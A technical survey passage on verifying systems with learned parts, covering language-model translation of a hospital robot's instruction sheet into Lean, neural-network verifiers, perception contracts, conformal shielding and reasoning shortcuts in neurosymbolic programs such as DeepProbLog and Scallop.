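Of the 471 statements in the handbook set, 289 were incorrect. Many of these were planted, so a smaller share of accepted statements would be wrong in ordinary use. The combination accepted fewer than 2% of the incorrect statements, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.5, but it also flagged nearly half of the correct ones. A statement has to pass every check, so each additional check can only reduce the accepted errors and add false alarms. The comparison therefore does not show how much the numerical and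 vacuity checks contributed on their own. Experts who reviewed flagged statements found 61 defects among those that another dataset had labelled correct, so some flags on supposedly correct statements were justified.

Mei and Douglas needed about two person-months to translate roughly 1,000 entries, a tenth of the handbook, with people reviewing the doubtful ones. A fifty-rule instruction sheet would produce few enough doubtful translations for a nurse and an engineer to review together.

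A nurse can check how a system has interpreted her words without knowing Lean, if the system shows its interpretation in ordinary language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for undergraduates who write proofs in ordinary language. It translates each step into Lean and displays its interpretation beside what the student wrote. It also highlights ambiguous references and shows the meaning it has chosen. The researchers studied how 23 participants used this feedback to revise their proofs. Students know what they meant, so they can spot a misreading that an outside expert might miss.

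In the hospital, such a display might read "A call always lets the robot enter an occupied corridor, even while staff are moving a bed", and the nurse would probably object. But language models also write the descriptions in LeanSide, and a model that guesses the intended rule might describe that rule instead of the formula. The nurse should also see what the formula allows in a few concrete cases, which a solver can compute without a language model.

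### Agreement between language models

Agreement between two models' formulas is strong evidence that they match the text only if the models tend to make different mistakes. A round trip gives weaker evidence because the new formula depends on the original one. If the model drops the exception about beds, both the back-translation and the new formula will lack it. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that such an omission passes their test. Having different models translate the original text separately is a better test.

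Even then, the models may share errors. If two models each mistranslate 10% of rules independently, both are wrong on 1% of rules. If half of each model's errors come from wording that misleads both, both are wrong on at least 5%. The edited proofs suggest that shared errors are common. Five of the models in Gui and colleagues' study usually restored the original number, so they would mostly agree on a number that is not in the edited text.

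Agreement is therefore least reliable when a rule is unusual. Suppose the sheet forbids robots to enter an *empty* isolation room, because staff must first confirm that it has been disinfected. Two models could both write "occupied", because such rules usually forbid entering occupied rooms. A language model that judges translations, like VeriCoT's premise judge, might accept "occupied" for the same reason.

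A different model can still help to find errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures in GPT-5.2's translations of traffic rules, the share that passed rose from 83% to 91%. But a pass was about as reliable as before, since 12.5% of the passing rules had an unrelated or contradictory back-translation, compared with 13.7% when GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own failures. When two formulas disagree, the solver returns a specific case in which they differ, and a nurse can decide that case, so disagreement is often more useful than agreement.

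### From mathematics to law, medicine and instructions

Most of these measurements come from mathematics, where translation is easier in some ways. A translator can use the expert-reviewed definitions in Lean's library Mathlib. For the Texas rules, Amrollahi and colleagues first had to create a vocabulary of nearly 200 terms with the help of a language model. When the vocabulary lacked a term, the original and new formulas sometimes used different substitutes. The hospital would likewise have to define "occupied" and "called", and decide, for instance, whether a call to another corridor counts.

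Legal rules and instructions also refer to one another. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule separately, so they did not test whether a model can follow a reference to another section. They do not claim their results extend to other kinds of text. Neither the studies above nor Ren's test of EG-VAR covered medical guidelines or instructions to staff.

FaithformBench's method can't be applied directly here, because nobody can prove or refute "do not enter when occupied". Editing the text still works, since it only requires checking whether the change appears in the formula. The hospital could copy its sheet, change "thirty minutes" to "forty minutes" or delete the exception about beds, and have the model translate the edited copy. If the formula still contains thirty minutes or the exception, the model is writing what such sheets usually contain instead of what this one contains.

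For safety-critical uses, Amrollahi and colleagues advise having a formal-methods expert review their system's translations before relying on them, even when the translations pass the tests. An expert can review the robot's instructions because the sheet changes rarely and the hospital can translate it long before the robot reaches a door. But the ward manager, not the expert, has to decide what "unless called" ought to mean, and should then rewrite the sentence so that nurses and robots follow the same rule: "Do not enter an occupied corridor unless a nurse has called you to it. Even then, wait while staff are moving a bed."

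## Taking premises from learned perception

The robot's `camera` premise comes from an image classifier. Unlike the instruction sheet, the camera's images are new each time, so nobody can review them before the robot moves. Engineers therefore have to establish in advance how reliable the classifier is. They can prove some facts about its calculations, but they can only measure how often the corridor is empty when the classifier outputs "clear".

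### What a neural-network verifier proves

A neural network is a long formula made of *neurons*. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and a common kind, the ReLU neuron, outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. A *neural-network verifier* tries to prove that for every input in a stated set, the network's output meets a stated condition. For image classifiers, the usual condition is *local robustness*. Given an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε, it requires that:

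> for every image x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, then class(x′) = class(x)

In other words, changing each pixel by at most ε never changes the classifier's answer. Even a small image has too many variants to test one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges instead.

Consider a toy classifier with two inputs, a and b, which are the brightness of two neighbouring patches of the image. It has two neurons and adds their outputs:

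> h₁ = max(0, a − b)
>
> h₂ = max(0, b − a)
>
> score = h₁ + h₂

The classifier reports "clear" if the score is below 0.25, because a person usually stands out against the wall. Suppose a is 0.50 and b is 0.55, which gives a score of 0.05. With ε = 0.05, a can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55 and b anything from 0.50 to 0.60. Then a − b is at most 0.05 and b − a is at most 0.15, so h₁ is at most 0.05 and h₂ at most 0.15. The score therefore can't exceed 0.20, which is below 0.25, and this proves that the classifier reports "clear" for every image in the set.

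This bound is looser than necessary, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. If the threshold were 0.18, the calculation would fail to prove the property, although the property would still hold. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, h₂ is zero and the score is at most 0.05. If a is less than b, h₁ is zero and the score is at most 0.15. Together the cases prove a bound of 0.15. This method, called *branch and bound*, always gives an answer for a ReLU network if it has enough time, but each neuron can double the number of cases.

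### How far the tools reach

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. The organisers set 3,618 problems, each with a time limit, on 553 networks. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was used in only 18 of the problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025. The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and PyRAT came third.

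*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,082.

The sets of images in these problems often cover only tiny changes. One benchmark, for indoor robots whose cameras move slightly, gives movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples, far less than a delivery robot's camera shakes. Another benchmark uses two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and changes each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. These networks had to be shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

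The verifier is also part of the trusted base, and some verifiers make mistakes. Under the stricter of two scoring rules in the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. SobolBox did so 55 times, NeuralSAT 5 times and CORA twice. SobolBox's proofs are unsound by design, because it estimates the range of outputs from samples. Because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers still implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which the computer running the network does not use. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

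### Robustness around a mistake

The toy image, with brightness values of 0.50 and 0.55, could show the patient in a grey gown against the grey wall. The classifier reports "clear", and the verifier has proved that it would do the same for every similar image. Local robustness means that these answers agree with each other, not that they match what is in the corridor, so if the classifier is wrong about one image, it gives the same wrong answer for similar ones. The hospital wants the classifier to report "occupied" for every image that shows a person. No verifier can prove that it does, because nobody has a formula that defines "shows a person" in terms of pixels.

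One of the competition's benchmarks avoids the need for such a formula by using a second network to generate the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a road with a vehicle at that distance. The perception network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The specification now refers to distance instead of pixels, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. A similar proof for the hospital would cover the grey-gowned patient only if the generator could produce images of her, and checking this raises the same difficulty of defining which images show a person.

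### Carrying a network property into a proof assistant

Verification is more useful when a network's inputs already have a clear meaning. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind, using its current and previous sensor readings. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

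Their tool, Vehicle, has a language in which engineers state the required property of the network once. Vehicle then translates the property for a network verifier, and exports it to the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra. It can also use the property to train the network. Write N for the network, S for the ordinary software around it, W for a model of the physical world, Φ for the safety of the whole system and ψ for the property of the network. The proof then has two parts:

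> **Network verifier:** ψ(N)
>
> **Proof assistant:** for every f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f)))

Together they give Φ(W(S(N))). For the car, with s₁ as the current reading and s₀ as the previous one, ψ is:

> if |s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s₀| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

The network therefore has to change the car's sideways velocity by roughly s₀ − 2s₁. A short calculation shows why this is enough. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind, and the network's output is then added to the velocity. Let w₁ and w₂ be the wind in two successive steps, e₀ and e₁ the sensor's errors, and δ the difference between the network's output and s₀ − 2s₁. Substituting these into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity, and the car's next distance from the centre line is:

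> p₂ = (w₂ − w₁) − 2e₁ + e₀ + δ

Daggitt and colleagues assume that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Since δ is smaller than 1.25, the car is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the centre. The next sensor reading is therefore below 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step.

If the sensor's error could reach 0.5, the same sum would be 3.75, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the car stays within 3 units. Engineers can use Vehicle to find how accurate a camera has to be, but the proof still takes that accuracy as a premise.

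The first paper on the tool, *Vehicle* (2022), describes an Agda proof for a car steered by a network of more than 20,000 nodes. Agda could not evaluate the network, so it relied on a stored record of the verification. The network verifier is therefore part of the trusted base here too. *Vehicle* (2024) describes how engineers can write specifications in units such as metres and leave the conversion into the network's inputs to a separate function. Daggitt and colleagues have since used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, in a model where time is continuous. They believe it is the first such proof in a general-purpose proof assistant.

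### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* specifies how wrong a camera may be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a definition that applies to a whole control system. Let x be the true state of the world, e the conditions, such as light and weather, and h(x, e) the output of the perception software. R is a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and M(x) is the set of outputs that the contract allows when the state is x. The contract has to meet two requirements:

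> **Conformance:** for every x in R and every e among the named conditions, h(x, e) is in M(x)
>
> **Correctness:** for every x in R, whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R

For the hospital, a contract can treat the two kinds of error differently. If the corridor is occupied, the classifier must report "occupied". If it is empty, the classifier may report either "clear" or "occupied", since a false alarm only makes the robot wait. The safety proof then takes one line:

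```lean
theorem enters_only_if_empty
    (Occupied ReportsClear Enters : Prop)
    (contract : Occupied → ¬ReportsClear)  -- conformance
    (program : Enters → ReportsClear) :    -- from the robot's software
    Enters → ¬Occupied :=
  fun enters occupied => contract occupied (program enters)
```

This is the "only if" that the safety officer wanted. Engineers can prove `program` by verifying the robot's software, but they cannot prove `contract`, which the grey-gowned patient makes false. Testers still know exactly what to look for, because a single image of a person that the classifier reports as "clear" refutes the contract.

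Miao and colleagues also use contracts while a vehicle is driving. The true state is unknown then, so they work backwards from an observation y to all the states that could have produced it:

> M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

The controller acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If the camera estimates that the car in front is 20 metres away, but the true distance could be anywhere from 15 to 24 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 15. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the perception software conforms to the contract. They could not derive M⁻¹ from the software, so they trained another neural network to estimate it from about 5,000 pairs of true states and observations.

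Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 driving simulator scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all of them. With two learned networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe (73%) and increased the average completion time in them by only 2.8%. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to violations of conformance.

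In separate test data, 91.2% of observations conformed to the contract. The proof requires all of them to conform, so it does not apply to this system as a whole, and the 73% is a measured result. The three controllers used the same perception networks, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. When perception cannot be made reliable enough, a controller that is more tolerant of perception errors may help.

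### Error rates and base rates

If a classifier sometimes breaks its contract, engineers can measure how often. A *confusion matrix* records, for each true state, how often the classifier gives each answer. Suppose that tests of the corridor camera give these figures:

| True state | Reports "clear" | Reports "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 4% | 96% |
| Nobody present | 99% | 1% |

The miss rate is 4% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The robot needs the chance that someone is in the corridor when the camera reports "clear", which also depends on how often people are there (the *base rate*).

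In 10,000 visits to a corridor where people are present 5% of the time, someone is there on 500 visits, and the camera misses them on 20. On the other 9,500 the corridor is empty, and the camera correctly reports "clear" on 9,405. Of the 9,425 "clear" reports, 20 are wrong, or about 0.2%. If people are present half the time, the camera misses someone on 200 of 5,000 visits and correctly reports "clear" on 4,950 of the other 5,000. Now 200 of 5,150 "clear" reports are wrong, or about 3.9%. The camera's error rates are the same in both cases, but its "clear" reports are wrong about 18 times as often in the second.

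The measured rates are uncertain. If the 4% comes from 8 misses in 200 images of people, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%.

A confusion matrix can also stand in for the classifier in a model of the whole system. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of an experimental system that uses a camera to steer aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can describe how a taxiway produces every possible image, but the model needs only the probability of each position estimate given the true position. A *probabilistic model checker*, which calculates the chance of an event over all possible runs, can then compute how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

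Such models usually draw the error at each step independently. For the corridor camera, this makes the chance of missing a person twice in a row 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. But the patient in the grey gown sits still, so each image of her looks almost the same as the last. A classifier that misses her once will probably miss her again, so taking ten pictures adds much less safety than the model predicts. A second sensor that works differently, such as a heat sensor, would probably help more.

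### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

With *conformal prediction*, the classifier outputs a set of possible answers, and engineers choose how often the set must contain the true answer. Suppose they want 95% and have 99 labelled images not used for training. For each image, they calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true answer. They take the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the classifier outputs every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

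If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true answer. In general, for a chosen error rate α:

> P(the true state is in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof holds however inaccurate the network is, but a worse network produces larger sets. The proof does require the old and new images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

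The guarantee is an average over all images, which can be misleading in a quiet corridor. If people appear in 5% of images, a system that always gave the set {clear} would meet the 95% guarantee but miss every person. The hospital should calibrate the system separately on images that contain people, so that the guarantee holds for those images as a group.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) combines these sets with a *shield*, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too dangerous. The shield first works out, for each possible true state, which actions keep the chance of failure over the next five steps within a limit λ. When the camera outputs a set of states, the shield allows only the actions that are acceptable in all of them. If the set is {clear, occupied}, the hospital robot has to wait. If no action is acceptable in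 every state, the system is *stuck* and needs a fallback, such as calling a person.

The researchers tested the shield on a simulated version of the taxiing problem, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The robot's position and heading had 15 possible combinations, and they collected 5,500 images to train, calibrate and test the network. They chose coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and used a model checker to analyse runs of up to 30 steps.

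The conformal shield generally reduced the chance of failure compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception. At 95% coverage, the robot also completed some missions more often with the conformal shield. At higher coverage levels, the sets were larger and the robot was very likely to get stuck, so it completed fewer missions than with the other shield. Failures fell at those levels partly because a stopped robot cannot leave the taxiway.

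Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on failure only for an agent with perfect perception. If it never gets stuck and starts in a safe state, its chance of failing within n steps is at most:

> 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest shield in the experiments has λ = 0.1, so over 30 steps the bound is about 96%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Lowering it to 1% would require a λ of about 0.0003. The paper leaves the safety guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images come from an agent that acts at random. A shielded agent visits different positions and sees different images, which are not exchangeable with the calibration images, so using the shield can weaken the statistics behind it.

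Even when coverage is valid for each image, the chance that every set in a run contains the true state falls as the run gets longer. At 99.5% coverage per image, and if errors are independent, about one in seven 30-image runs has at least one set that omits the true state.

### After a change of setting

Suppose the hospital tests its camera at night, when people are in the corridor 5% of the time, and then uses the robot during the day, when they are there half the time. In the base-rate example, this alone raises the share of wrong "clear" reports from 0.2% to 3.9%. If the hospital also buys new gowns, the miss rate may change as well. The two changes affect the guarantees differently:

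| Result from the old setting | Patients wear new gowns | People are present more often |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness proof | Still true, but only near the old images | Still true |
| Perception contract | Conformance may fail | No change, as it covers each state separately |
| Confusion matrix | The miss rate may rise | The rates hold, but more "clear" reports are wrong |
| Conformal coverage | May fall | May fall, unless calibrated separately on people |

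The system that always outputs {clear} would drop from 95% coverage to 50% in the busier corridor. Lean would still accept `enters_only_if_empty` in all of these cases.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to test whether previously measured error rates still apply. They replace each error rate with a confidence interval and use a model checker to find the lowest chance of success for any rates within those intervals. When the system moves to a new setting, they collect new data and estimate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals, which they call the validity confidence.

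In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point in a square 12 units wide, using noisy estimates of the point's location. The model checker's lower bound on its success rate was 58%. In four tests in the original setting, the agent always succeeded, and the validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. Peper and colleagues then added a constant error of between 2.45 and 3 units to the estimates. Over ten settings, the success rate fell from 50.5% at the smallest error to 2.5% at the largest, so the bound was false in all of them. The validity confidence was correctly low, at 0.0000 each time.

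These cases were easy to detect because Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors, for which they could not tell whether the system had left the verified range. Their validity confidence is also the median over all states of the system, so nearly half the states could fit the old intervals badly without lowering it. In a hospital, those might be the states in which a person is in the corridor.

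Before the robot starts work in a new ward, the hospital should therefore collect labelled images there, including many of people, and compare the miss rate with the old interval. The hospital also has to measure how often the corridor is occupied during the hours the robot will use it. A person has to stand in the corridor and do this count, because the robot's camera would leave out the people it fails to detect.

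## Training perception and logical rules together

Engineers need hand-labelled images to train and test the corridor camera, and labelling is slow. The hospital may have far more records of outcomes, such as whether an alarm went off. Some systems use such records alone to train the perception component. A neural network supplies probabilities for basic facts, a logic program combines them into an answer, and training adjusts the network until the answers match the records. Nobody labels the facts, so the network can get them wrong while the program still produces the right answers.

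### DeepProbLog

The standard example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*. Their program receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give the sum. The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but not the digits themselves. The program is short:

```prolog
nn(m_digit, I, [0,...,9]) :: digit(I,0); ... ; digit(I,9).
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.
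```

The first line passes an image I to the network `m_digit`, which gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability. The second line is a logical rule, with `:-` meaning "if" and commas meaning "and". Under this rule, Z is the sum of images X and Y if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5, and the second image 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 2. A sum of 7 can come from 3 + 4 or from 5 + 2:

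> P(7) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The multiplications assume that the two digits are independent. Without that assumption, the same four numbers allow any probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

The two products can be added because 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 exclude each other. With other rules, more than one reason for a conclusion can hold at once. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm. Adding the probabilities gives 0.3, which double-counts the case where both happen. The correct probability is 0.28. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the rules into a diagram whose alternative branches exclude each other. It then multiplies at each "and" and adds at each "or", which gives the exact probability.

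Suppose the training data gives the sum of the two images as 9. Only 5 + 4 gives 9, and its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. DeepProbLog calculates how this probability would change with each of the network's outputs, and training adjusts the network to raise it. The network then assigns a higher probability to the first image being a 5 and to the second being a 4. The adjustment is stronger for the first image because 5 had the lower probability.

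Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that classified pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because there were more digits to misread.

### Scallop and later systems

Exact calculation can become very slow, since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that gives up exactness for speed. One of its methods keeps only the k most probable proofs of each answer, with k = 1 by default. For the sum 7, Scallop would then keep 3 + 4, drop 5 + 2, and report 0.72 instead of 0.74. If the rules contain no negation, dropping proofs can only make the probability too low.

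Li and colleagues tested Scallop on a maze game in which a figure has to reach a flag without meeting a ghost. A network identifies what is in each cell of a five-by-five grid, and logical rules find a path that avoids ghosts. The system learns only from whether the figure reaches the flag. After 50 games, it succeeded in 99.4% of tests, while a purely neural system reached 84.9% after 50,000 games. Much of this advantage comes from the programmers, who wrote the rules for finding a path and divided the image into cells. The 99.4% is the share of tests in which the figure reached the flag, so it doesn't show how accurately the network recognised ghosts.

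DeepProbLog remains the usual reference point. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call it perhaps the best-known system of its kind in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026). Later work often keeps the general scheme and replaces one part. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) presents a method intended to make the logical calculation scale better and applies it to DeepProbLog programs. Takemura and Inoue, in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix. NeSyDM replaces the network with a diffusion model, which fills in the facts a few at a time. Most of the published evidence for these systems comes from benchmarks, many of which use handwritten digits.

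### Right answers from wrong facts

Suppose the hospital's corridor has a fire door at each end, and a warning lamp lights when exactly one of them is open. The hospital has thousands of pictures of the doors and a log of the lamp. Engineers write the rule for the lamp and train a network to recognise open doors in the pictures, using only the log as labels.

The rule is *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when its two inputs differ. Let a and b say whether each door is open. If a network reports every open door as closed and every closed door as open, it negates both inputs. Two inputs that differed still differ, and two that were equal are still equal, so the lamp's state comes out right every time. Lean can check all four cases:

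```lean
theorem same_lamp (a b : Bool) :
    Bool.xor (!a) (!b) = Bool.xor a b := by
  cases a <;> cases b <;> rfl
```

The system can therefore answer perfectly even if every basic fact it relies on is false. More pictures would not help, because the theorem already covers every combination of open and closed doors.

This is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the answers are right and obey the rules but the learned facts do not mean what their names suggest. It can arise whenever the rules lead to the right answer from wrong facts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which introduced the term, stresses that the problem is not specific to DeepProbLog.

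A shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the facts. If the robot's software adds the rule "drive through when both doors are open", the robot will drive at two closed doors. In a similar example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, a car has to stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still stops correctly. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

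The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rules, the training examples and the network. With two doors and a network that sees both at once, 16 mappings from true to reported facts always get the lamp right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network classifies each door separately, the only shortcut left is negating both facts.

Digit addition has no such shortcut if one network reads each image separately and the examples cover all pairs. Two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d. If the network reads both as c, then 2c = 2d, so c = d. With fewer pairs, shortcuts are possible again. For example, if the only training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

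### How often shortcuts occur

A network could in principle learn the right facts even when a shortcut exists. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often it does. They tested DeepProbLog; the *semantic loss*, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules; and *Logic Tensor Networks*, which replace true and false with degrees of truth.

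They first used training data with every combination of facts, and kept 30 training runs per method that fitted the answers almost perfectly. On an XOR task with three inputs, every run had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, the share of runs that did so was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they made the models process each input separately, the share fell to zero in all cases. This is consistent with the example of the doors, because negating two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, while negating three reverses it.

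Separate processing was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In one test, the models saw only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. The same sum can come from either kind of pair, as with 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, so a network can swap even digits for odd ones. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores, which are out of 100 and fall when a model misses cases or reports false ones.

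| Task and training | Answers | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with three remedies combined | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| A few digit pairs, sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| The same pairs, products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| The same pairs, sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving scenes, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes, facts also labelled | 68.2 | 60.5 |

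On the even and odd pairs, the model trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 for answers and 0.2 for facts, so it got nearly every sum right but misclassified nearly every digit.

The driving scenes are the most relevant to a robot. The model had to choose among four actions, using 21 facts such as whether the road was clear. DeepProbLog's choices always obeyed the safety rules, but it scored only 39.4 on the facts. Labelling the facts during training raised this to 60.5 but lowered the score on the actions by about three points. Even 60.5 is too low for a premise about whether someone is in the way, though the score was low partly because some of the labels were poor.

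### Remedies

The three remedies combined in the table were labels for facts, a penalty for using some digits much more often than others, and a *reconstruction* penalty, which requires the model to redraw the image from the facts it reports. None of them solved the problem alone for any method. Combining all three worked for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but the semantic loss still scored only 47.2 on facts.

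Requiring a network to reconstruct its input from its labels prevents it from giving two digits the same label, because that label would not specify which digit to redraw. The network can still swap labels consistently, however. For example, if it labels every open door "closed", it can learn to draw an open door from that label.

Adding a second task can be more effective, as the scores for sums and products show, but the training examples still matter. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that learning both the sum and the product of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2, rules out every shortcut. This is wrong, because a network could swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 and still get all four answers right. Adding the pair 5 and 3 would rule out this swap.

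The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the facts. But in the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of facts, and 21 yes-or-no facts have about two million combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling by comparing each image with *prototypes*, which are averages of a few labelled examples. If images of different facts form clearly separate groups, this excludes as many shortcuts as full labelling. However, the overview lists four strategies that researchers have tried on the driving scenes, including full labelling and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut.

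### The dispute over independence

If two readings of the facts fit the training data equally well, the network's output should at least reflect that uncertainty. Whether it can depends on an assumption DeepProbLog makes when it multiplies the probabilities of facts, which is that the facts are independent given the image. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) criticised this assumption in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

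The doors show the difficulty. Suppose the lamp is on, and the lamp's log cannot settle which door is open. An honest report would give 0.5 to "only the first door is open" and 0.5 to "only the second door is open". A network that treats the doors as independent can only give each door its own probability, p and q, and the probability that the lamp is on is then:

> P(on) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With p = q = 0.5, the formula gives only 0.5, although the lamp is certainly on. It equals 1 only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0. A network that predicts the lamp perfectly must therefore assign each door a probability of 0 or 1, even if it is wrong about both.

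*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the independence assumption helps learning. In its experiments, the assumption avoided a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a model that could give several acceptable answers settles on one. The paper also argues that van Krieken and colleagues' conclusions come from a non-standard version of the semantic loss that omits negative examples, and do not directly apply to standard systems.

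According to the overview, which van Krieken co-wrote, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken et al., 2025) proves that for most ways of combining facts, the independence assumption prevents a model from expressing doubt about its shortcuts.

The two sides partly address different questions, since the reply concerns how well a network learns and the example of the doors concerns what a trained network can express. Negative examples, such as records in which the lamp is off, would not change the formula or remove the double negation. An engineer who needs only the final answer may therefore reasonably assume independence for speed, but one who wants to reuse the facts needs another way to identify which are doubtful.

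*Bears* trains several networks and encourages each to find a different shortcut. If one network's output is that only the first door is open and another's is that only the second is, their average assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possibility and 0 to the impossible ones. The networks differ only on the facts that the training data leave undetermined, so people can label those facts first. Five to ten networks are usually enough. Like bears, NeSyDM does not remove the shortcuts, but it needs only one model, and according to the overview, its uncertainty estimates are at least as accurate.

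### What is guaranteed, and what to test

These systems are guaranteed to apply the rules correctly to the network's outputs. If the outputs are treated as certain facts, the answer follows from them by the rules. If they are probabilities, DeepProbLog computes the exact probability of the answer, assuming the facts are independent, and Scallop approximates it. The semantic loss gives a weaker guarantee, because it applies the rules only during training and the trained network can break them. In each case, the software that does the calculation is part of the trusted base.

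Verifying the network after training does not fix a shortcut. If a network's "pedestrian" output responds to red lights instead, a proof that the car stops whenever that output is on does not show that it stops for pedestrians. A perception contract stated in terms of the same output would have the same defect if nobody compared the output with real scenes.

Before the hospital uses learned facts in another deduction, its engineers should:

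1. Look for possible shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many a task allows, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes an exhaustive search for them and a way to add constraints that exclude them.
2. Label a sample of images for each fact that the new rule uses, and compare the labels with the network's reports. The sample should include combinations that were rare in training.
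3. Train several networks from different starting points if labels are scarce. When two networks disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on the same shortcut.
4. Test the new rule on cases that the old answer could not distinguish. The lamp is off both when the two doors are open and when they are closed, so the rule for driving through needs tests in both situations.

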